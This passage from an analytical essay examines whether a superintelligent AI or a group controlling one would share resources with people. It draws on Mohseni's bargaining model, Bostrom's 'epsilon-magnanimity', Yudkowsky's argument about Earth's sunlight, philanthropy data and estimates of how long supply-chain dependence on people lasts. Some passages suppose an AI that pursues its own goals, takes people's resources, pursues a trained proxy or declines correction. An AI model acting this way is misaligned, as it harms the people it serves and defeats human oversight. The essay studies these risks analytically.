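In the right-hand column, x_h falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001, so restoring people's old standard of living always takes one unit of the stronger side's output. Mohseni doubts that x_h could keep falling, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

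The amount of care required depends heavily on the assumption about goals. In the cases where the AI was most independent, bargained hardest and could do people the most harm, the typical care required was 0.98 if the value of its output grew with capability and 0.51 if it did not. Even 0.51 is well above indifference, though well short of perfect devotion.

### When the stronger side is a group of people

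Mohseni's formulas also apply when a company, a state or a small coalition controls the AI and everyone else is the weaker side.

| Symbol | When an AI is the stronger side | When a group of people is |
|---|---|---|
| x | People's share of resources | The share of everyone outside the group |
| θ | What the AI could produce without people, as a fraction of its full output | What the group and its machines could produce without outsiders |
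| κ | How far a unit of resources advances the AI's goal | How far a unit of resources advances the group's aims |
| α | The AI's care for people | The group's care for outsiders |
| x_h | The share people need to live as well as before AI | The share outsiders need |

Suppose the leaders of a state control its AI but still need outside engineers, doctors and soldiers for 30% of what they produce, so their independence is 0.7. They would give everyone else up to 30% of the resources. If people need 10% (x_h = 0.1), that is three times enough. If robots then replaced most of those workers and independence rose to 0.95, the leaders would give at most 5%, or half of what people need. The intelligence curse would therefore set in before the state could do without its people completely.

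A human group would probably start with more care for others than an unknown AI would. Its members have relatives and friends outside the group, and most members want to be liked. But they might care about only some outsiders. A president who cares deeply about her home town might be indifferent to a distant province, and a single value of α can't describe her attitude to both places.

Leaders may also care about a measure of well-being rather than well-being itself. Mohseni analyses this problem for AIs, which can learn to pursue whatever their training happened to measure. If only half the weight falls on people's real well-being and the rest on something that sharing doesn't change, an α of 0.9 has the same effect as 0.82. A government that judged its success by flattering statistics could have the same problem.

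When several AIs care about people, each would prefer that another support them. Mohseni shows that an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The generous AIs have less to reinvest, so their share of the economy shrinks. If even one AI cares too little, people's share eventually falls to x_h or below. The same could happen with rival companies or billionaires whose wealth grew with whatever they kept. One generous owner might therefore support people for some time but not permanently.

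People may also want to be able to remove those in charge, however comfortable their lives are. Mohseni adds this to the model by assuming that people value control over the AI as well as consumption. An AI that could get its way without people must then care about them enough to accept correction, even if its goals are limited and feeding everyone would take almost none of its resources. The more likely people are to use their control, the more it must care. Similarly, leaders who would happily pay everyone a pension might still refuse to hold an election they expected to lose.

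### What the model assumes

Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, bargains harder, can do them more harm and has less to fear from them. He notes that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the AI would keep needing them. To stop needing people, AI would have to be able to do all the work they do, and robots would have to be able to make everything needed for more computing.

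The model also treats each side as a single negotiator. Real populations are divided, and a supplier that no one can replace would do much better than the average person. Law appears in the model only as a cost that people can impose on the stronger side. Mohseni argues that once people had lost all leverage, any law that still protected them would depend on the goodwill of whoever enforced it, or on a constraint inside the AI.

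A side that neither needs people nor cares about them might still leave them alone. They would then miss out on the gains but keep their old standard of living, much like the workers in Restrepo's zone without AI. Mohseni expects people to become poorer only if the stronger side wants the land, energy or materials they rely on.

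## The view that sharing will be so cheap that slight goodwill is enough

Mohseni assumes that the stronger side always wants more for itself, so it has to care a great deal about people to share with them. The most hopeful view of sharing assumes instead that a controlling group might want only comfort, safety and a few grand projects for itself, and care slightly about everyone else. If the economy grew enough, the group could have everything it wanted and still support everyone else with a tiny part of what was left.

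### What a thousandth of output would buy

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year in 2026, or about $14,500 for each of 8.3 billion people. If output grew a thousandfold, 0.1% of it would equal today's world output. A group that kept the other 99.9% could still pay everyone about $14,500 a year, or $58,000 to a family of four.

| Share of output given away | If output grows 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
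|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $14.50 per person | $145 | $1,450 |
| 0.1% | $145 | $1,450 | $14,500 |
| 1% | $1,450 | $14,500 | $145,000 |

A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings. Bostrom and colleagues note that world output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace ten doublings would take about 350 years. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the economy could double every year or even every month once computers can run emulations of human brains.

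They write that it hardly matters whether a poor state spends 0.1% of its output on foreign aid or nothing. If an extremely rich state gave 0.1%, that might be enough to give everyone in the world an excellent life, and going from 0.1% to 10% would matter far less than going from zero to 0.1%. They therefore think it is more important to ensure that powerful people are at least slightly generous than to make them very generous. They call this guaranteed minimum "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

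The same reasoning applies to any goal that a modest amount of resources can satisfy. Suppose an official cares mainly about cheap meat and slightly about farm animals. While her country is poor, she allows factory farming. As it gets richer, cheap meat matters less to her, and eventually her slight concern is enough to make her restrict the practice, which she would never do if she didn't care at all. Real countries seem to be far from that point. The European Union has banned the barest cages for hens, but factory farms still produce most of the meat in rich countries, where many people say they care about animals.

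Bostrom and his co-authors suggest two ways to avoid zero generosity. Many owners could each keep some influence, or a single dominant group could be slightly generous. If each of ten owners had an independent 50% chance of being willing to give, the chance that none of them would is about one in 1,000, compared with one in two for a single owner. But a lone donor who controlled a tenth of the enlarged economy and gave away 0.1% of that share would provide only $1,450 per person.

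### Universal high income

Elon Musk, the world's richest person, whose companies build AI and humanoid robots, makes the boldest forecasts of this kind. According to *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (Gioino, 2026), he predicted in December 2026 that within five to ten years there would be a "universal epic income", enough for anyone to visit the Moon or Mars. In 2016 he had predicted a universal basic income, and in 2023 a universal high income.

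Musk's best argument concerns goods that are expensive to invent but cheap to copy. He points out that he can't buy a better phone than anyone else can. AI could make the same true of many other things, such as medical advice. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Musk told journalists at the White House in September that everyone would have better medical care than he has now. A reporter called out that people without jobs wouldn't get it, and Musk answered that jobs had always changed.

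He has said little about where people would get the money. When an interviewer asked, he suggested that people could rent robots and pay the rent out of what the robots earned, according to Gioino. This would work for the first few people to try it, but if anyone could rent the same kind of robot, renters would undercut one another until a robot's earnings barely covered its rent.

Musk has also written that the federal government should send out the cheques (Rajan 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used to favour a basic income but now prefers to give people an ownership share in what AI creates. He has proposed that large companies give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests paying for a basic income by taxing the relevant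 companies or raising the capital gains tax (Knight 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*).

All three men therefore want a government to provide the money rather than relying on owners' goodwill, and Altman and Amodei would have it tax companies or investors. Growth could still help, because owners have less reason to resist a tax of 0.1% than one of 20%. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects the world to get richer so quickly that people can seriously consider policies they never could before. But the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told Musk that abundance would come "only if the politics permits" it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

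### A billionaire and $77

In 2024, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to one version of this view, the argument that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagined an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and would have to give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky argued that Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

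Arnault's wealth means he could easily afford the gift, but it gives him no reason to make it. People couldn't count on buying the sunlight either. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted it that much and couldn't get one for less elsewhere.

Readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's narrower point, because Arnault chooses causes he cares about. The comparison is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system is enough to protect people. It doesn't refute the view, defended by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that a superintelligence might care about people slightly.

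Slight care could still be too little. Someone who would pay $1 to save a stranger won't do it if the rescue costs $10, and sunlight is only part of what an AI would give up by sparing Earth. It would also have to leave the planet's metals alone and keep its industry from overheating the air. An AI could care equally about a million things, such as other species or earlier AI models, and still leave Earth its sunlight. If it divided 0.1% of its energy evenly among them, each would get a billionth of the total, more than twice the fraction of the sun's output that reaches Earth. The greater danger may be that it cares about something close to human welfare but not the same, and uses the resources for that.

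Yudkowsky also explains why he expects AIs to keep wanting more. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even an AI with modest goals might build a harder-working AI to make sure those goals are met. The commercial argument gives a convincing reason to expect AIs to work hard on the tasks people give them, but a weaker reason to expect them to want unlimited resources for themselves, because a company can profit from an AI that works hard at a task and then stops.

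### When a small fraction is still a large cost

Whether slight goodwill is enough depends on how much the controlling group loses by giving up a little. Suppose it costs 1 unit of output to support everyone else. The group has R units and might value them in one of three ways:

- Limited goal: value = R up to 500, and nothing for any more
- Diminishing goal: value = ln R
- Steady goal: value = R

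The diminishing goal uses the natural logarithm, so more output always helps, but each extra unit helps less. Every unit helps equally under the steady goal, as it would for an AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible.

| Group's output | Loss with a limited goal | Loss with a diminishing goal | Loss with a steady goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
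| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.000001 | 1 |

Suppose the group's goodwill makes supporting people worth 0.01 to it. If its goal is limited or has diminishing returns, it refuses when its output is 10 and agrees once its output is 1,000. If its goal is steady, so that each extra paperclip matters as much as the last, it always refuses, even when the gift is a millionth of what it has, because it would still give up the same number of paperclips.

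Insatiable goals therefore threaten sharing less if each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before. Mohseni's result that the care required approaches perfect alignment depends on goals for which extra resources matter more and more compared with people's needs.

Most human wants seem to diminish as they are met. A second house is less useful than the first, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. Bostrom and colleagues think this is usually true of power as well, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. But the people who end up in control of superintelligence may not be typical, because getting there probably takes unusual ambition. Yudkowsky points out that some people stop working once they have made a million dollars, but Elon Musk kept going.

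### Competing for rank

Human goals can also be insatiable because people compare themselves with one another. Even if output grew a thousandfold and everyone could have a yacht, only one person could have the biggest. In a 1930 essay, the economist John Maynard Keynes separated needs that people feel whatever others have, such as hunger, from needs that they satisfy only by rising above others. He expected growth to satisfy the first kind but thought the second might be insatiable.

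Suppose two equally rich owners care only about which of them is richer. Neither wants to be the only one to give away 1%, because that owner would fall behind, but if both give 1% they stay equal. They might therefore accept a 1% tax on both of them but refuse to give the same amount voluntarily.

Rival states face a similar problem if their safety depends on relative strength. If two equally wealthy states grow at the same rate, but one also gives away 0.1% of its wealth every year, it will be about 5% behind after 50 years, or almost 40% behind if it gives away 1%. The smaller gift might be a tolerable risk, but a state in a close arms race might be unwilling to accept even that.

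Money would also protect people poorly against competition for land. Suppose everyone outside the controlling group together receives 0.1% of all income, and both groups spend the same fraction of their income on land. Those outside the controlling group could then afford 0.1% of Earth's land, an area about the size of Bangladesh for nearly 50 times its population. A law that reserved land for people would protect them better than a payment that looked generous at today's prices.

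Space offers far more room. Bostrom and his co-authors cite an estimate that automated spacecraft could eventually reach at least 10^18 stars, which is more than 100 million for each person now alive. But reaching them would take an extremely long time, and rivals might race to claim them first. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, expects land on Earth and objects made before superintelligence to become prestige goods because nobody can make more of them. He doesn't think unequal ownership of these goods would do much harm. That seems right for paintings but less so for land, because people need somewhere to live.

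Rivalry can also encourage giving, because people admire donors and name libraries after them. Records of past giving can partly show how often this happens.

### How much the rich give now

Foreign aid is the closest thing today to a gift from a powerful state to people who can't vote there. In 2024 it came to about $212 billion, or 0.33% of the donor countries' combined national income, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the United Nations target of 0.7%. The United States and several other large donors cut aid deeply in 2025.

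Donor governments gave about 0.5% of national income in the early 1960s. Their countries' income per person has at least tripled since then, yet they now give a smaller share, 0.33%. That share of an economy a thousand times larger would still give everyone in the world about $48,000 a year. Today's governments are therefore already generous enough to provide this amount, provided that they keep giving the same share and that the money reaches everyone.

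Much aid doesn't go to the world's poorest people. About 13% of aid in 2024 paid for refugees living in the donor countries, and other aid served strategic interests. If donors had instead divided all $212 billion among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would have received about $265, a large sum for someone who lives on less than $1,100 a year. Rich countries could already relieve most of the worst poverty for a small fraction of their income, but they haven't done so.

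Rich countries are far more generous at home than abroad, spending about a fifth of output on pensions, health care and other social programmes for their own people. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that nearly every developed country supports many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. But these people can vote, and many of them paid taxes while they worked. If a single state controlled superintelligence, its own citizens might do well while foreigners depended on something closer to today's foreign aid.

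Private giving varies much more from person to person. Bostrom and his co-authors put the average giving rate of the ten richest Americans at about 10% in 2018, when that group included Bill Gates and Warren Buffett. Forbes scores the 400 richest Americans on lifetime giving and has repeatedly found that most have given away less than 5% of their fortunes.

A few donors account for much of the giving. MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, has given away $26 billion, Fortune reported in June 2026. Musk said that her giving made the world worse. In 2025 she made a third of America's $19.2 billion in "megagifts", which together came to less than 0.3% of the more than $7 trillion that American billionaires own. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) estimates that the gifts Musk and Anthropic announced in October 2026 equal about two days of American pay.

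The Giving Pledge is a direct test of whether very rich people give as much as they say they will. Buffett, Gates and Melinda French Gates started it in 2010, and more than 250 people have since promised to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Nobody can enforce the promise. A 2025 review by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, found that 32 of the 57 original American signatories were still billionaires, and that their combined wealth had more than doubled after inflation. It also found that only eight of the 22 American signatories who had died had kept the promise.

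This is partly because fortunes have grown faster than their owners gave them away, and that gap would widen much more quickly in an economy that doubled every year. Living signatories can still keep their word. But a promise to give money away at death would do little for people who needed it right away, and even less if medical advances let the owners live for centuries.

Americans of all incomes gave about 2% of national output to charity in 2024, a share that has changed little over 40 years of economic growth, according to the annual Giving USA survey. Only about 6% of that money went to international causes. Human generosity rarely falls to zero, which favours the hopeful view if people remain in charge. But donors choose whom to help, and distant strangers tend to get little. We can't infer from this evidence how much an AI with its own goals would give.

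### Living well without power

In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes an essay from the blog No Set Gauge about a future in which the money does arrive and everyone is comfortable. The essay compares this future to a richer, more unequal Norway where nobody's position ever changes, and where someone might be important only because an uncle had once worked at OpenAI. Because AIs would be better than people at everything, people could compete for status among their friends but could not affect the wider world.

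Alexander is less troubled by this. He suggests that the very rich might move to their own planets, so that most people never meet anyone richer than themselves. Or each of them might rule a different planet and compete for subjects by offering better living conditions. The second possibility has the same weakness as Thompson's rival AIs, because rulers will compete for subjects only if they want subjects.

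Altman seems to think comfort is not enough. In August 2026, he said the right approach was for people to "deeply control the future" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). The newsletter writer Weeks objects that private schemes for sharing AI's gains could make people dependent on companies instead of giving them a say as citizens.

Trammell and Ho rank schemes for sharing wealth by how much control over capital each scheme gives people, and philanthropy gives them none. They describe a possible "philanthropic equilibrium" in which the owners of robots give money away every year because other owners would refuse to cooperate with anyone who didn't. This equilibrium could last for a long time, but a shock or a new agreement among the owners could end it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such an equilibrium.

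Dependence on gifts can discourage people from criticising the giver even while the money keeps coming. An owner who pays everyone $14,500 a year could stop paying his critics. He would lose nothing and they would lose their whole income, so most would-be critics would probably keep quiet even if he never cut anyone off.

Bostrom and colleagues want people to keep at least enough power to run their own lives, perhaps through rights that nobody can take away. A generous group might grant this, since letting people choose where to live and what to say would use few resources. But it might still refuse to hold an election it expected to lose, because economic growth doesn't make losing power a smaller sacrifice.

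## Whether one group could hold the technology and supply itself

People depend less on a controlling group's goodwill if a rival offers similar AI, or if the group needs them to keep its own AI running. As of December 2026, several companies sell models of similar quality and all of them rely on suppliers they don't control, though either of these conditions could change without the other.

### How far ahead the leaders are

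Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count three leading developers, or "maybe three and a half" if they include Elon Musk's xAI.

Companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, are close behind. Most of these companies are Chinese. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

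Other measurements of the gap between open and closed models give similar or longer times. Epoch AI found an average of four months in early 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model matches closed models from at least six months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete and puts the gap at about 4.4 months. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the trends cover too short a period to rely on.

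These figures may understate the lead, because developers also have models they haven't released. A lead of a few months could also become more valuable. If the best AI doubles in usefulness every six months, a three-month lead makes it 1.4 times as useful as its closest rival. If AI researchers shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make it eight times as useful.

Prices for a given quality of AI have dropped quickly. OpenAI launched its o3 model at $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), and in August 2025 it launched the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25. By September 2026, the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one, according to Mozilla.

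### Why a lead has been hard to turn into a monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, such as a railway between two towns. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly. The usual argument is that training a model is expensive but producing each answer is cheap, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost.

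Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. They cite rough estimates of $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to run ChatGPT, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. If two firms each trained such a model and divided the customers, they would spend $7 billion in total instead of $6 billion. One firm could still serve everyone for less, so the market fits the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, but customers pay enough to support both firms.

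Companies that follow the leader can also spend much less. A model's performance improves slowly as its developer uses more compute to train it. Suppose its error rate follows this rule:

error rate ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

A rival with a tenth of the compute would then make only about 12% more errors. Better methods also help followers. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it.

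Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having the most users makes a leader unbeatable, as it can in social media. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more human writing, some of which came from users. Developers now rely more on having models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and any company with good engineers can set up this training.

The record so far supports Goldstein and Salib. Within a few years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model. But these companies sell their best models, which makes copying easier. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, points out that rivals can train their own models on the answers a leader's model gives to customers. Even OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, which included a graph of its performance,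 helped others reproduce it. A developer that kept its best model for its own use would give rivals less to copy, though it would also lose revenue.

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips, chip factories and electricity. Even with dozens of good models available, most of the gains could go to whoever owned the computers that run them. Competition between companies would also protect people less if one government took charge of all the leading developers in its territory.

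### How much of the value innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value they created in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the rest went to customers, because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell. If AI follows this pattern, its developers will not keep most of the gains, even if they want to.

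There are already signs that one group may not be able to keep the technology to itself. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best open models can do many of the programming tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. They also report that investors worry about AI models becoming a commodity, with many sellers and thin profits.

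AI might still differ from earlier inventions. The inventor of a better loom had to sell looms or cloth, but a company with superintelligence could use it to enter almost any industry and invent the next product before competitors had copied the last. A competitor that copied the model would also need the chips and electricity to run it. If these were scarce, the value that used to go to customers could go to data centre owners.

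Nordhaus's figure is also an average share, and even a small share could be a very large sum. If AI added $100 trillion a year to the value of world output, 2% would be $2 trillion. The other 98% would go mainly to people with money to spend, who might not include workers whose wages had collapsed.

### What a leading developer still needs from others

Competition affects how the gains are divided, but it can't make a group of developers need people. If three companies could each run a whole economy with robots, none of them would have to hire anyone, however fiercely they competed. As of late 2026, all developers are far from being able to do this.

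| What a developer needs | Who supplies it now | What would replace the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | For the most advanced chips, only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that print the circuits | A machine that took decades to develop, and the firms that make its parts |
| Chip fabrication | Mostly TSMC of Taiwan, for the most advanced chips | New factories and the skill to run them with few defects |
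| Minerals | Mines in many countries, with China refining most of the rare earths | Automated mines and refineries |
| Electricity | Power companies and the makers of turbines, transformers and solar panels | Its own power stations, and factories for their parts |
| Sites | Landowners and the governments that grant permits | Its own land, and either permission to build or the power to do without it |
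| Skilled staff | Researchers, engineers, electricians and technicians | AI and robots that work without supervision |
| Robots | Makers of motors, gears, sensors and batteries | Robots that can build robots |

Some companies are taking over parts of this chain. Google designs its own AI chips, but it relies on other companies to manufacture them, and those companies need ASML's machines. A developer that bought a chip factory would still have to buy equipment, chemicals and spare parts for it.

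A developer could keep existing AI running for a while without most of these suppliers. If it received no new chips and a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year, it would still have 59% of them after five years. It would still need electricity and repairs, but it would need chip makers mainly to grow. A group with modest goals might therefore become self-sufficient sooner than one that always wanted more.

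AI developers also still need their own staff. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure measures how often a person is involved, not how many people the company needs. If each engineer could steer ten times as many changes, the company could do the same work with a tenth of its engineers and the figure would still be 88%.

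Robots have further to go. In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that rate applies to each part, a robot that handles 1,000 parts a day makes about 40 mistakes that somebody has to correct, and packing parts is much easier than repairing a lithography machine. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis the same month, the best general-purpose language model controlled a simulated humanoid successfully in 61 of 100 attempts.

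### How long dependence on people might last

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to automate office work before physical work, because office tasks are done on computers and leave more data to learn from. At first, AI would direct human workers, perhaps watching through their phone cameras and telling them what to do next. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because average workers would become about twice as productive, better management would roughly triple what firms produce, and former office workers would double the number of manual workers.

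AI's owners would need many workers during this stage, but no particular ones. If AI could guide a former accountant through wiring a data centre, the skills an electrician spent years learning would no longer be scarce. Davidson and Hadshar note that having AI direct workers might make them easier to substitute for one another.

The need for manual workers would shrink once robots could build more robots and the factories that make them. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of self-replicating robots might at first double in about a year, and they check this estimate with two methods.

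- **Factories.** American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their equipment and buildings. If all of it went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under skilled AI management could do it faster.
- **Robots.** A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and matched the best workers could do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would add to the cost, so a year is more realistic.

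They also expect the process to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. These assumptions make a large difference. Companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, and reaching 100 million would take about ten doublings:

| How fast the number of robots doubles | Time to go from 100,000 to 100 million |
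|---|---|
| Every six years | 60 years |
| Every year | 10 years |
| Every year at first, then twice as fast after every three doublings | About 5 years |

Nobody knows whether 100 million would be enough for a self-sufficient economy, or far more than a single company would need. Car makers could speed up the early doublings by switching their factories to making robots.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more detailed estimate using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that if robots did all the work and the economy put everything it could into expansion, output would double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years allowing for construction delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets production methods change to suit robots and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

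These speeds apply to an economy that has already replaced its workers. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double, because there are few robots and not enough machine tools to make them quickly. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* likewise finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Minerals would limit growth less, since mining is only about 1% of output and even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only slightly.

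These estimates suggest that developers would keep needing other people for roughly three to ten years after AI could do all office work. Three years would require enormous investment from the start and few delays from regulators. It could take longer than ten years if some physical skills proved hard to automate, or less if superintelligence quickly invented better ways of making things. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and both studies rely on figures from factories designed for human workers.

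Dependence on workers could fade before automation is complete. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, an economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move into the remaining work. Workers would lose bargaining power, though, since a strike would fail if 19 unemployed people were available to replace each striker.

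### Whether one country or company could pull away

A group could also become self-sufficient by growing until the rest of the world hardly mattered to it. In his Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether one country could do this without attacking anyone. Today, large and small economies can grow at the same percentage rate, so their relative sizes stay the same. If AI and robots made growth speed up as an economy got larger, a lead would widen by itself. Davidson uses this formula:

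Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the speed of growth. Suppose two economies that do not trade start at sizes 60 and 40, and k is 1/6,000.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 60 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 96 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Growth in the formula eventually becomes infinite, so it can describe a real economy only until that economy reaches physical limits. The formula also implies that a country that starts with less than half of world output can't pull away from the rest. The United States has about a quarter, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves as a single economy three times its size. Davidson thinks its lead in AI could plausibly take it above half, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

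A country that stopped trading would lose output, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so an ambitious government might accept the loss. It could also avoid most of the loss by replacing foreign suppliers gradually.

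Davidson considers copying a bigger obstacle. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by helping, for example, German workers build robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales, which Davidson thinks would take a large and well-coordinated effort. He is unsure whether a country could manage it.

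In the German example, how much the factory's owners keep also depends on whether AI companies compete to work with the factory. If several do, the owners can make them bid against one another and might keep most of the gains. A single AI company could demand most of the gains for itself, even though it would still need the factory.

Outgrowing the world would be harder for a company. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings. A company that started with $1 trillion would overtake that after nine doublings, if the rest of the world's capital did not grow. In his scenario, competitors catch up after nine months, so the company's capital would have to double every month. If it doubled once a year, the company would need a nine-year lead, far longer than any developer has today.

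Davidson calls this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". He later raised his estimate because he thought such a company would probably have AI well beyond human level. His scenario assumes that no government intervenes, although governments would have strong security reasons to intervene.

A group can outgrow the rest of the world without becoming self-sufficient. A country with 90% of world output would still have to bargain with a foreign company if only that company could make an essential machine. Even a much smaller group would not have to bargain with anyone if it made everything it needed.

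### Why some suppliers have leverage and most workers do not

The members of a group do not each gain power just because the group is necessary. In Mohseni's model, interchangeable suppliers undercut one another no matter how badly the stronger side needs what they sell.

Suppose a developer produces output worth 100 a year, but only 40 if it lacks either a chip-making machine or 100 welders. Only one company sells the machine, while 1,000 people can weld. The machine maker can bargain over the 60 that the developer would lose without it, and an even split gives it 30. The developer would also lose 60 without any welders, but when one welder asks for more, it can hire another, so each welder earns only what they could get elsewhere.

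ASML is in the machine maker's position today, and TSMC is close to it. Most ordinary workers are in the welders' position. A few people, such as the best AI researchers, have skills rare enough to give them leverage, but they would lose it if AI learned to do their work.

The welders could get a better deal by acting together. Mohseni notes that no one can undercut a coalition that controls an input. But a union would need to include nearly everyone able to do the job, which would be almost impossible if AI could train a beginner in a week. A chip company, by contrast, can keep competitors out with patents, secrets and decades of experience.

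Even a sole supplier's leverage is limited by how long it would take to replace that supplier. If the developer needed ten years to build its own version of the machine, it would lose 600 in output if the supplier refused to sell. If AI engineers could build it in a year, the developer would lose only 60. A credible plan to build a substitute would be enough to push the price down, so the supplier's position could weaken long before the substitute existed.

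Mohseni also gives a numerical example in which a small elite controls what an AI depends on, such as chips. Even if the AI doesn't care about the elite at all, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI can do almost everything alone. Everyone else becomes worse off much earlier unless the AI cares about them. Average living standards could therefore rise while most people became poorer.

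Who else benefits from a chip company's leverage depends on who can make the company share its gains. ASML's profits go to its shareholders and employees, and the Dutch government can tax those profits. A taxi driver in Amsterdam might therefore benefit through public services, but one in Nairobi would probably get nothing. Trade between an AI company and its suppliers could continue for years without protecting most of the world's population.

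### How to tell when dependence is ending

Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. A superintelligence that could not make its own chips would still need suppliers, while a less capable AI with a complete robotic supply chain might not.

How much a developer spends on an input is a poor guide to how much it needs the supplier. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, but factories would soon stop without it. A better measure is how much output a developer would lose if a supplier stopped cooperating, and for how long. For each essential input, governments could ask developers and their suppliers:

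- How many months could operations continue on existing stocks?
- How many independent suppliers are there?
- How long would it take to replace the only supplier of an input, with the best AI helping?
- How many hours of human work does each new chip, robot or megawatt of power require, counting the work of suppliers?

The last of these would show automation spreading through the supply chain even if every stage still involved a few people. For robots, it would help to know how often a person has to step in and what share of the work of building robots is done by other robots. For software, the number of engineers needed for a given amount of progress would be more informative than the share of code changes that involve a person.

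Inspectors would have to measure competition separately. Comparisons of public models would miss a developer that had stopped selling its best one, so inspectors would have to test unreleased models too. They would also need to know who controlled the world's compute, because a company only three months behind the leader might not have enough chips to serve the leader's customers.

Some warning signs would be easy to see. A developer might buy mines and machine-tool makers, build power stations that served only its own sites, or start using robots to make parts for robots. Any one of these could be an ordinary business decision, but a developer that did all of them while withholding its best models from customers would probably be preparing to manage without other people.

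## What others could still do to the controlling group, and how sharing bears on security

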